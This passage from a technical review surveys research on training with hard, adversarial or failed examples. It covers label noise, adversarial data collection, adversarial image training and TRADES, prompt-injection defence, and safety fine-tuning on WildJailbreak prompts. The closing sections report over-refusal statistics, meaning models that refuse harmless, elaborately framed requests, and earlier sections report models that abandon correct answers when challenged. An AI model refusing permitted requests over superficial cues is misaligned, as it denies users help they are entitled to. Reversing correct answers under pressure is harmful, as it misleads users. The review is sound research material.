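| | Resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | **61.7%** | **60.2%** |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | **80.4%** | **68.7%** |

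For the two smaller models, keeping a right answer was much harder than accepting a correction, so resist-only training was close to hard-only training. It roughly doubled accuracy on the hard half and lowered accuracy on the easy half by about 40 points. These models mostly changed their answers when challenged before training, but afterwards they mostly kept their answers, whether or not the challenge was correct.

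The 70-billion-parameter model lost even more on corrections and gained nothing on resisting. Reversal can't be the whole reason, because after some resist-only runs the model declined to answer questions at all. Its average accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, before any challenge, fell from 73.1% to 43.9%, though results varied very widely across the three seeds.

Balanced training gave the best overall accuracy for all three models, and both Llama models resisted better after it than after resist-only training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined how the balanced 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to switch answers. They could predict its decision with 96% accuracy from the probabilities it gave to the two competing answers alone. Like the second feature in the example, these probabilities are a cue that works whether the challenger is right or wrong, and a model trained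 on only one kind of dialogue has little reason to learn to use it.

### Wrong labels gather among the failures

An earlier calculation showed how a 1% rate of wrong labels can become 9% among the examples a model fails. The concentration gets worse as the model gets better. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, and the model disagrees with the true answer at a rate *e*. The share of wrong labels among its recorded errors is then

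$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-e)}{\varepsilon(1-e)+(1-\varepsilon)\,e}$$

If 2% of labels are wrong, mislabelled examples make up 7.5% of the apparent errors for a model with a 20% error rate, 28% for one with a 5% error rate, and 67% for one with a 1% error rate. Selecting the examples with the highest loss raises this share further. If a model gives the true class a probability of 95%, its loss is 0.05 when the label is right and 3.0 when the label is wrong, so mislabelled examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently are among the first selected.

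Wrong labels also make the features a developer wants the model to learn look less reliable. If 2% of the labels in the two-feature example are flipped, about 16% of the cases where the shortcut seems to fail are mislabelled. The second feature usually disagrees with the recorded label in those cases, so its match rate among hard cases drops from 80% to 71%, even though it predicts the true label as well as before.

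Audits of existing data show that bad questions are concentrated among models' errors, as the formula predicts, though how strongly varies a lot. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen older benchmarks. In SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, 30 of 300 questions were badly written or mislabelled, and they caused 77% of the errors made by leading models of the time. In GSM8K, 27 of 300 questions were bad, and they caused 48% of the errors. But bad questions caused only 5% of the errors on high-school mathematics, and none on two program-generated logic benchmarks.

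In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, which is a training set rather than a test set. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault in real software. Hidden tests decide the reward, and a correct fix can fail them, for example because a test calls an internal function that the fault report never mentions. Two language models judged every test condition that a fix had to satisfy. Where either flagged a possible problem, coding agents wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it.

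In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These verdicts about the tests rest partly on language models' judgement of which fixes are reasonable, but human annotators' labels from another study showed a similar contrast (61% against 21%). The team got more direct evidence by adding the missing requirement to the task description, which raised the number of successes in eight attempts by 2.1 on average. One task went from zero successes to seven after the team added one sentence.

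The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on either audited or original tasks, matched in number and difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two coding benchmarks. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. Those tasks give GRPO no reward gradient, so their faulty tests had done little damage. The harm came from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which supplied about a fifth of the groups that yielded a gradient. A pass-rate filter does not remove these tasks.

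This suggests that dropping still-unsolved problems, as *Magistral* does, is less protective than it might seem, at least for coding. Supervised fine-tuning has no similar safeguard, because it also trains on wrong answers the model would never have produced itself.

Researchers still disagree about how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on partly incorrect data and reports that performance fell sharply below the original model's when 10% of the data was wrong. For RLVR, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to those from clean labels with up to 30% wrong, and Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance declined steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with no safe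 level and a measurable loss at 20–30%. The last two findings may differ mostly in how small a loss counts as "close". A developer whose full dataset has 2% wrong labels could reach these levels by keeping only the examples that a good model fails.

In some datasets, though, label errors don't explain most failures. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared two sets of labels for the same test items and found that a trained classifier was wrong on 39.9% of the items where the labels differed and 12.2% of the rest. The items with differing labels were about 3.5% of the total and accounted for 11% of the mistakes, while the other 89% were on items where the labels agreed. Disagreement also doesn't always mean a label is wrong. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found that filtering out predictable examples leaves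 too many on which annotators disagree, and some of those are questions with more than one defensible answer.

### Questions written to fool a model

Around 2020, many researchers gathered errors more deliberately, through adversarial data collection. People write examples while a live model answers them, and earn a bonus when it gets one wrong. The researchers hoped that training on these examples would teach models not to rely on shortcuts.

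Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed crowdworkers the openings of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions on each. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool one of two language models of the period, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. Workers who fooled the model with all five questions doubled their pay.

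Kaushik's team built two training sets from the BERT group's questions. One contained questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions. A comparison set came from the workers who had no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions, with the same number per passage. The table shows the percentage of questions that a third model, RoBERTa, answered exactly right after training on each set.

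| Test questions | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that fooled BERT | **49.2** | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Standard questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | **74.4** |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | **66.4** |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | **47.0** |
| DROP (mostly numerical reasoning) | 34.1 | **38.1** | 24.4 |

The first two columns are the cleanest comparison for hard-only training because the workers, passages and incentives were the same and only the selection differed. Training on only the questions that BERT got wrong raised RoBERTa's score by about one point on questions of that kind and lowered it by four to six points on every other test in the table. Writing questions adversarially did much less harm than selecting them this way.

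Training on adversarial questions hurt BERT more than it hurt RoBERTa. On nine of twelve outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on standard questions instead, with gains of more than ten points on six. The main exception was DROP, which was also built adversarially.

The selected questions were skewed by type. Of 1,130 held-out standard questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 of the 1,130 questions that BERT had answered incorrectly. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so training on its failures gave the new model fewer examples of them. Numerical reasoning was more common in the adversarial questions, which fits the result on DROP.

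Wrong labels may also cause some of the damage. Validators saw only about a fifth of the questions, and any errors they missed would tend to collect in the set that fooled BERT. The study can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of the skew in question types. Adding 23,100 ordinary questions to the training data reduced the harm but didn't remove it. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT's deficit from training on questions that had fooled it shrank from 11.6 points to 7.1.

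Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier projects had run too few rounds. They ran 20 rounds of a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, using only ten passages. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements with no model, 550 to try to fool a model that never changed, and 550 to try to fool a model retrained on everything collected so far in its group.

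Standard data was ahead after the first four rounds. By round 20, the retrained-model data was clearly best, with 26% fewer errors than standard data on about 1,000 test statements that experts had written without trying to fool any model. The best model scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the standard-data model; people scored 93.2%. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, which was not used to collect the data. It scored 85.8% with the retrained-model data and 83.1% with the standard data, or 16% fewer errors. On two outside datasets, all the training sets gave similar results.

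Differences in how the data was collected help reconcile the two studies. Wallace and colleagues kept every statement whose label passed a check by at least three other workers, including statements the model had answered correctly. Their data therefore resembles the random adversarial questions more than the set that fooled BERT. They also retrained the model between rounds, which gave writers a reason to look for new weaknesses instead of exploiting the old ones again.

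Their data also weakened shortcuts without reversing them. A model that saw the statement without the passage guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the standard data and 69.7% in the retrained-model data. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to a moderate rise in *h*, well below the level at which the shortcut becomes evidence for the opposite answer.

### Training on the hardest part of a dataset

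Developers more often select hard examples from data they already have. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on a full dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each correct label after every pass. For each example, they called the average of these probabilities the model's confidence and their standard deviation its variability. They then trained new copies of the model, each on one third of the data. The results below are for WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions about which of two options fills a blank, and WSC, an independent set of similar questions.

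| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | **79.7%** | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence (easy) | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the lowest confidence (hard) | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability (ambiguous) | 78.7% | **87.6%** |

This is good evidence for training on hard data, with no sign of a reversal. One likely reason is that the model learned most of WinoGrande easily, so even the hardest third would have included many examples it eventually got right. Its labels were also unusually accurate. A confidence-based detector flagged only 31 of about 40,000 examples as suspect, compared with 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset for the same kind of task that Wallace's team used. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were mislabelled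 or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

The WinoGrande scores probably make training on hard data look more effective than it is, because the dataset's creators filtered its test questions to remove predictable ones. On two larger datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, models trained on the hard third of the data scored about the same on ordinary test questions as models trained on a random third, with a difference of no more than about half a point.

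The benefit disappeared when the selection became stricter. Models trained on the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande did no better than chance, while random subsets of most of those sizes still worked. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples fixed the problem and gave higher accuracy than a random subset on WinoGrande, but not on WSC. The models that failed seem not to have learned the task at all, whereas a reversed shortcut would have pushed their accuracy on easy questions below chance.

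RoBERTa is small by current standards, and the advantage of hard examples has mostly not carried over to larger models. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, applied five measures of difficulty, including confidence and variability, to Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They fine-tuned the models on 1% to 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Picking the hardest examples sometimes helped, but no measure was reliably better than random selection, which was often the best method.

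They suggest that difficult examples cover too little of the task. To measure coverage, they clustered the training examples by the model's internal representations, then compared how the full dataset and each selected subset were spread over the clusters. Random subsets always matched the full dataset most closely, and accuracy fell as the mismatch grew (correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Subset size may explain part of this correlation, since small subsets tend both to cover less and to train worse models.

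Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, report how the narrowing might harm a model over several stages of fine-tuning. Compared with random selection, selecting the quarter of the data with the highest loss raised the score on the current stage from 58.2 to 61.9. But it lowered the score on shifted or held-out tests from 54.0 to 48.1 and increased average forgetting of earlier stages from 4.8 points to 8.6. The paper describes the model only as an "8B-class open LLM" and gives few details of the training, so these figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

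Pandia's team also tested coverage more directly by selecting one example from each cluster, regardless of difficulty. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, as expected if a random sample already covers the task. On Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions where a small random sample can miss entire types of tasks, it did better than every other method they tried.

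## Training on worst-case altered inputs and the loss of clean accuracy

An attacker can make an easy example hard by altering the input, often so slightly that a person would not notice. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, was 92.2%. Its robust accuracy, measured on images an attacker has altered within a fixed limit, was 0% when the limit was 8/255 of each pixel's range.

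The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training image with an altered version that the current model finds especially hard:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, work out which way to change each pixel to raise the model's loss, and move every pixel a small step that way. If a pixel has gone past the limit, bring it back. Repeat this several times, often about ten.
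3. Update the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with the original labels.
4. Move to the next batch and run the attack afresh, because the updated model has different weaknesses.

As a formula, this is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label, and Δ for the set of alterations δ within the limit. The inner maximum is the attack in step 2 and the outer minimum is the update in step 3.

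In this standard form, adversarial training is hard-only training. The original image is only the attack's starting point, and the formula has no separate term for its loss. This differs from training on a model's failures because making no change (δ = 0) is always within the limit, so the loss on an original image can never exceed the loss on its worst altered version. If training could push the worst-case loss close to zero, clean accuracy would be nearly perfect too. In practice the worst-case loss stays high, and a model can then improve on altered images by getting worse on the originals. The adversarially trained version of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 41.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to 79.6%.

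### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues describe a simple task in which some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 0.95. Each of *d* weak features follows a normal distribution with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

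With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature points to the right class only 51% of the time. Averaging all the weak features shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, a third of the mean, so the average is right 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on these features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from η*y* to −η*y*, which makes their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

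Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error rate of at most *e* satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

At *p* = 0.95, the right side is 19*e*. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier reaches it by using the strong feature alone.

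The bound comes from inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. These make up about 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features indicate the correct label, and about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature does. The classifier can't tell whether such an input has been attacked, so each percentage point of clean accuracy it gives up gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

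We can use the same numbers to work out what mixing clean inputs into training would do. Let *m* be the weight on altered inputs and 1 − *m* the weight on clean ones. Switching from the weak features to the strong one adds 5 points of clean error and removes 95 points of robust error, so it lowers the weighted total error whenever 0.95*m* is greater than 0.05(1 − *m*), which means *m* above 0.05. A half-and-half mixture therefore leads to the same classifier as training on altered inputs alone, and adding clean data has no effect here until it makes up 95% of the mixture.

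Rerunning the attack as the model changes also matters. If a developer altered the inputs only once, against the original model, the weak features would reliably point to the wrong class, and the best rule on that data would be to reverse them, as with the shortcut in the earlier two-feature example. A fresh attack defeats a reversed rule because the attacker only has to leave the weak features unchanged.

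### Mixing clean and altered images

The effect is less abrupt on real images. Tsipras and colleagues also trained on batches that were half clean and half altered, and compared the results on CIFAR-10 at three attack strengths. Ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy and at most 1% robust accuracy.

| Largest change per pixel | Clean, half and half | Clean, altered only | Robust, half and half | Robust, altered only |
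|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | **90.1%** | 89.6% | 69.1% | **69.9%** |
| 4/255 | **88.3%** | 86.5% | 55.6% | **57.8%** |
| 8/255 | **84.7%** | 79.6% | 37.6% | **41.9%** |

At the strongest attack, the mixture recovered 5.2 of the 12.6 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, mixing recovered 1.8 of the 1.9 lost points at the strongest per-pixel attack and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. The amount of robust accuracy lost by adding clean examples therefore depends on the task.

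### How much of the loss comes from limited data

In the task with one strong feature, more data would not help, because no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that such a classifier must exist for image recognition, because people still recognise the altered photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had already partly answered this argument by noting that people score below models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

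Raghunathan's team show that altered examples can do harm even when their labels are correct and a perfect model exists. In their example, with numbers added here, a linear model has two unknown weights whose true values are 1 and 0. When several solutions fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest weights, so with no relevant data both weights are 0. Adding one example in which both features equal 1 and the correct answer is 1 changes both weights to 0.5, the smallest values that fit. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away.

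If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in ordinary data, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If the variances are equal, it falls to 0.5. The error rises in the first case because there are too few examples to determine both weights. Adding enough examples would prevent this.

This suggests a remedy called robust self-training. A developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled images and uses it to label many new ones. The developer then trains a second model on both sets, with a loss on the clean images as well as on altered versions of them. Raghunathan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

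| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | **96.4%** | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | **58.5%** |

Without the extra images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points compared with an ordinary model that also used them. Limited data therefore explains part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but more than half of the loss remained in this experiment.

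Some of the improvement probably comes from the clean loss rather than the unlabelled images. Another method used the same images but trained the model only to give the same prediction before and after an alteration. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 83.2%, lower than that of adversarial training with no extra images. The methods also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

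The two teams also found opposite trends as the labelled data grew. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the gap in clean accuracy shrink on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw adversarial training help clean accuracy when data was scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when there was more. Raghunathan's team describe theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, if the attacker is weak enough, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. Both findings could be right if the two experiments covered different parts of such a curve, but neither experiment shows that they did.

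Adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy, even without extra data. Raghunathan and colleagues studied attacks that rotate a photograph by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10%. They tried ten random alterations of each image and trained on the worst. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Tilted and off-centre photographs also occur naturally, so training on these hard examples probably helped the model with ordinary ones.

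### The size of the loss across 186 models

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the scores of an ordinary model with the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table gives each group's mean clean accuracy minus that of ordinary models with a matching architecture.

| Test images and attack limit | Robust models | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches | Best single model |
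|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) | −0.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) | −6.9 |

Bunzel found a comparison for 184 models, but 94 of these are proxy matches, which use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact one. Proxies matter most on CIFAR-100, where using only exact matches narrows the mean gap by 3.5 points. But that leaves only ten models, so some of the change may come from which models remain.

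Bunzel counts two robust models with higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper also reports a CIFAR-10 model 0.17 points ahead, which would make three. Only the ImageNet comparison is an exact match. That model's advantage may come from a better training recipe, since Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published work instead of retraining the models. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest CIFAR-10 group also had extra training data, which would make the accuracy loss from adversarial training look smaller than it is.

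The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. In the same group, mean clean accuracy rose from 84.6% for models published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy.

### TRADES and its single coefficient

The best-known way to limit the loss is to put a clean term back into the objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that a model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can flip. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

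$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here *f* gives the model's probabilities for the classes, and the first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The KL term measures how much an attack changes the class probabilities. The label appears only in the clean term, so the KL term rewards consistency whether or not the prediction is correct. The coefficient β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms.

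Two models classify the same image, which has two possible classes. A confident model gives the right class a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the altered one, while a steady model gives it 70% on both. The clean losses are 0.11 and 0.36, and the KL terms are 0.23 and 0. At β = 1 the confident model has the lower total (0.33 against 0.36), but at β = 6 the steady model does (0.36 against 1.46). Standard adversarial training counts only the loss on the altered image, which is also lower for the steady model, and it has no coefficient that could change this.

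If β is too high, the model can lower its loss by giving nearly the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues construct a task where the most accurate classifier has no natural error but 100% robust error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. As β grows, TRADES moves towards the classifier that always gives the same answer.

On CIFAR-10, with a small network called ResNet-18, they measured the effect of the coefficient directly.

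| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **91.3%** | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | **50.6%** |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3.

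On a larger network, standard adversarial training reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy. TRADES with β = 1 did better on both, at 88.6% and 49.1%. With β = 6, the setting that *SORA* (2026) still uses for CIFAR-10, TRADES scored 84.9% and 56.6%. So the clean term can raise both accuracies as well as trade one for the other, although the same type of network scored 95.3% on clean images with ordinary training. Using the same 500,000 unlabelled images as before, Raghunathan and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 84.0% to 89.7% and its robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%.

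### Whether the hardest images need the strongest attack

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, examined whether adversarial training focuses too much on the hardest images. They measured how far an attack moved a model's raw outputs. In an adversarially trained model, the outputs moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that the model has already over-learned the images it still gets wrong, and that training harder on them only distorts the boundary between classes. However, successful attacks might move the outputs less anyway, because an image close to the boundary needs only a small push to cross it.

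The method adds a term that makes the outputs change evenly as the alteration grows, instead of barely changing. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 82.9% to 83.2% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 55.4% to 57.5% and its robust accuracy from 24.5% to 25.1%. These gains are small. The one clear exception was MART, a method that treats misclassified images differently from the rest, where adding the term lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.9% to 75.4%.

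Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Robust Alignment*. They picked out the images that a model classified correctly but that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could flip. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and weakening it by a suitable amount raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the model much less robust. At least on CIFAR-10, a developer can therefore use weaker attacks on the most fragile images with little loss of robustness.

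Most of these experiments train a network from scratch. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) start from a pretrained vision transformer, which is closer to how developers fine-tune language models. They also update only the 3.6% of weights that respond most strongly to the attack, to test whether changing fewer weights limits the loss of clean accuracy. They measure robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

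| Adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | **96.3%** | 0% |
| Standard, all weights | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| Standard, 3.6% of weights | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| TRADES, all weights | 86.2% | 41.4% |
| TRADES, 3.6% of weights | 87.0% | 41.0% |
| MART, all weights | 75.9% | **44.7%** |

Neither pretraining nor freezing most of the weights prevented the loss of clean accuracy, and with the standard objective, freezing made the loss slightly worse. The choice of objective had a larger effect, as MART gained 3.5 points of robust accuracy over standard adversarial fine-tuning but lost another 9 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, standard adversarial fine-tuning of all weights lowered clean accuracy by 22 points, from 86.1% to 64.1%.

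### What carries over to language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and searching through possible wordings is slow. Many methods for language models therefore alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual objective, which adds a loss on altered harmful prompts to a loss on normal instructions and their answers. Like TRADES, this objective includes a term for ordinary inputs.

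In TRADES, the clean and altered images are versions of the same photograph and have the same label, whereas the harmful prompts and normal instructions in safety training are different requests that call for different responses. If the normal instructions include few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a model can perform well on both sets of training data and still refuse such requests.

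The numbers for images don't transfer to chatbots either. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues depends on how far an attacker can move each feature and how reliable the strong feature is, and there is no obvious way to measure these for a chatbot. A small change to an embedding may also not correspond to any text an attacker could type.

Language models also seem to lose more clean accuracy as they are made more robust. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model has to process. In one configuration, increasing the embedding attack from five steps to ten cut the success rate of injections from 3.3% to 2.2%, but accuracy fell from 83.0% to 69.7% on GSM8K and from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro. Training on a fixed set of written attacks gave a success rate of 1.8%, lower than with either embedding attack.

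That result covers one model and six configurations, and more emphasis on hard attacks does not always hurt general performance so much. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder adversarial examples more weight during training. It reports substantially fewer successful attacks across several models, with a loss of general ability similar to that of earlier methods.

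## Safety training on adversarial prompts and the refusal of harmless ones

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, including ones that an attacker has put in an elaborate framing. Harmless requests can have elaborate framings too. For example, a medical student might describe her course, her supervisor and an upcoming presentation before asking which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal.

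If every elaborately framed training prompt is harmful and is paired with a refusal, at least three rules fit those prompts perfectly.

| Rule | Framed harmful prompts | Plain harmless prompts | Framed harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refuse elaborate framings | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Refuse harmful requests | Right | Right | Right |

Adding plain harmless prompts to the training data rules out refusing everything. Refusing harmful requests and refusing elaborately framed ones still fit the data equally well, because, of the prompts considered here, the two rules disagree only on harmless ones with elaborate framings, which the data lacks. A real model can already recognise some harm and won't adopt any of these rules completely, but nothing in the data stops it from moving towards refusing prompts because of their framing.

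*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains over-refusal in much the same way. Harmful training prompts contain harmless cues as well as harmful ones, and models learn to refuse in response to both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an example with a very simple cue, "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse toxic prompts more often can also make it refuse more questions like this.

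The wording of the target answers also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each safety response into a statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Even stock openings that contained no refusal made models more sensitive to superficial cues. One plausible reason is that a model can learn to produce a stock opening without working out what is wrong with the request.

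### Fine-tuning on prompts the model fails

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested how much over-refusal this kind of training causes. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and prepared the data separately for each model:

1. They took 5,000 harmful prompts with elaborate framings from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and sampled 64 responses to each.
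2. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses became the prompt's difficulty score.
3. They dropped prompts that never drew a harmful response, which had no failures to learn from, and prompts that always did, which had no safe response to train on. This left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model.
4. For each remaining prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe responses at random as the target for supervised fine-tuning.

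They then compared five training sets.

| Training set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hardest half of the pool | None |
| Random | Random half of the pool | None |
| Control | None | Plain |
| Hard-Mixed | Hardest half of the pool | The same number, with elaborate framings |
| Random-Mixed | Random half of the pool | The same number, with elaborate framings |

The "hardest half" is hard only relative to the rest of the pool. For at least 63% of the prompts in this half, the 8B model gave a harmful response in fewer than 40% of attempts, so it usually handled them safely.

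The team tested each model on three sets of harmful prompts and three sets of harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each model refused, followed by attack success (the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response). WJ stands for WildJailbreak and WG for WildGuardMix, another public collection.

| Model | Training | Refusals, framed WJ | Refusals, framed WG | Refusals, plain WG | Attacks, WJ | Attacks, WG | Attacks, ClearHarm |
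|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | **22.4%** | **20.2%** | **4.5%** | 11.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| | Control | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% | 12.8% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| | Hard | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% | **2.1%** | **0.3%** | 0.1% |
| | Random | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 0.9% | **0.0%** |
| | Hard-Mixed | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| | Random-Mixed | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% | 7.9% | 4.4% | **0.0%** |
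| 3B | None | **14.3%** | **21.8%** | 5.1% | 20.1% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| | Control | 17.6% | 28.1% | **4.1%** | 11.8% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| | Hard | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% | 1.1% | **0.0%** | **0.0%** |
| | Random | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% | **0.9%** | **0.0%** | **0.0%** |
| | Hard-Mixed | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% | 3.4% | 1.8% | **0.0%** |
| | Random-Mixed | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% |

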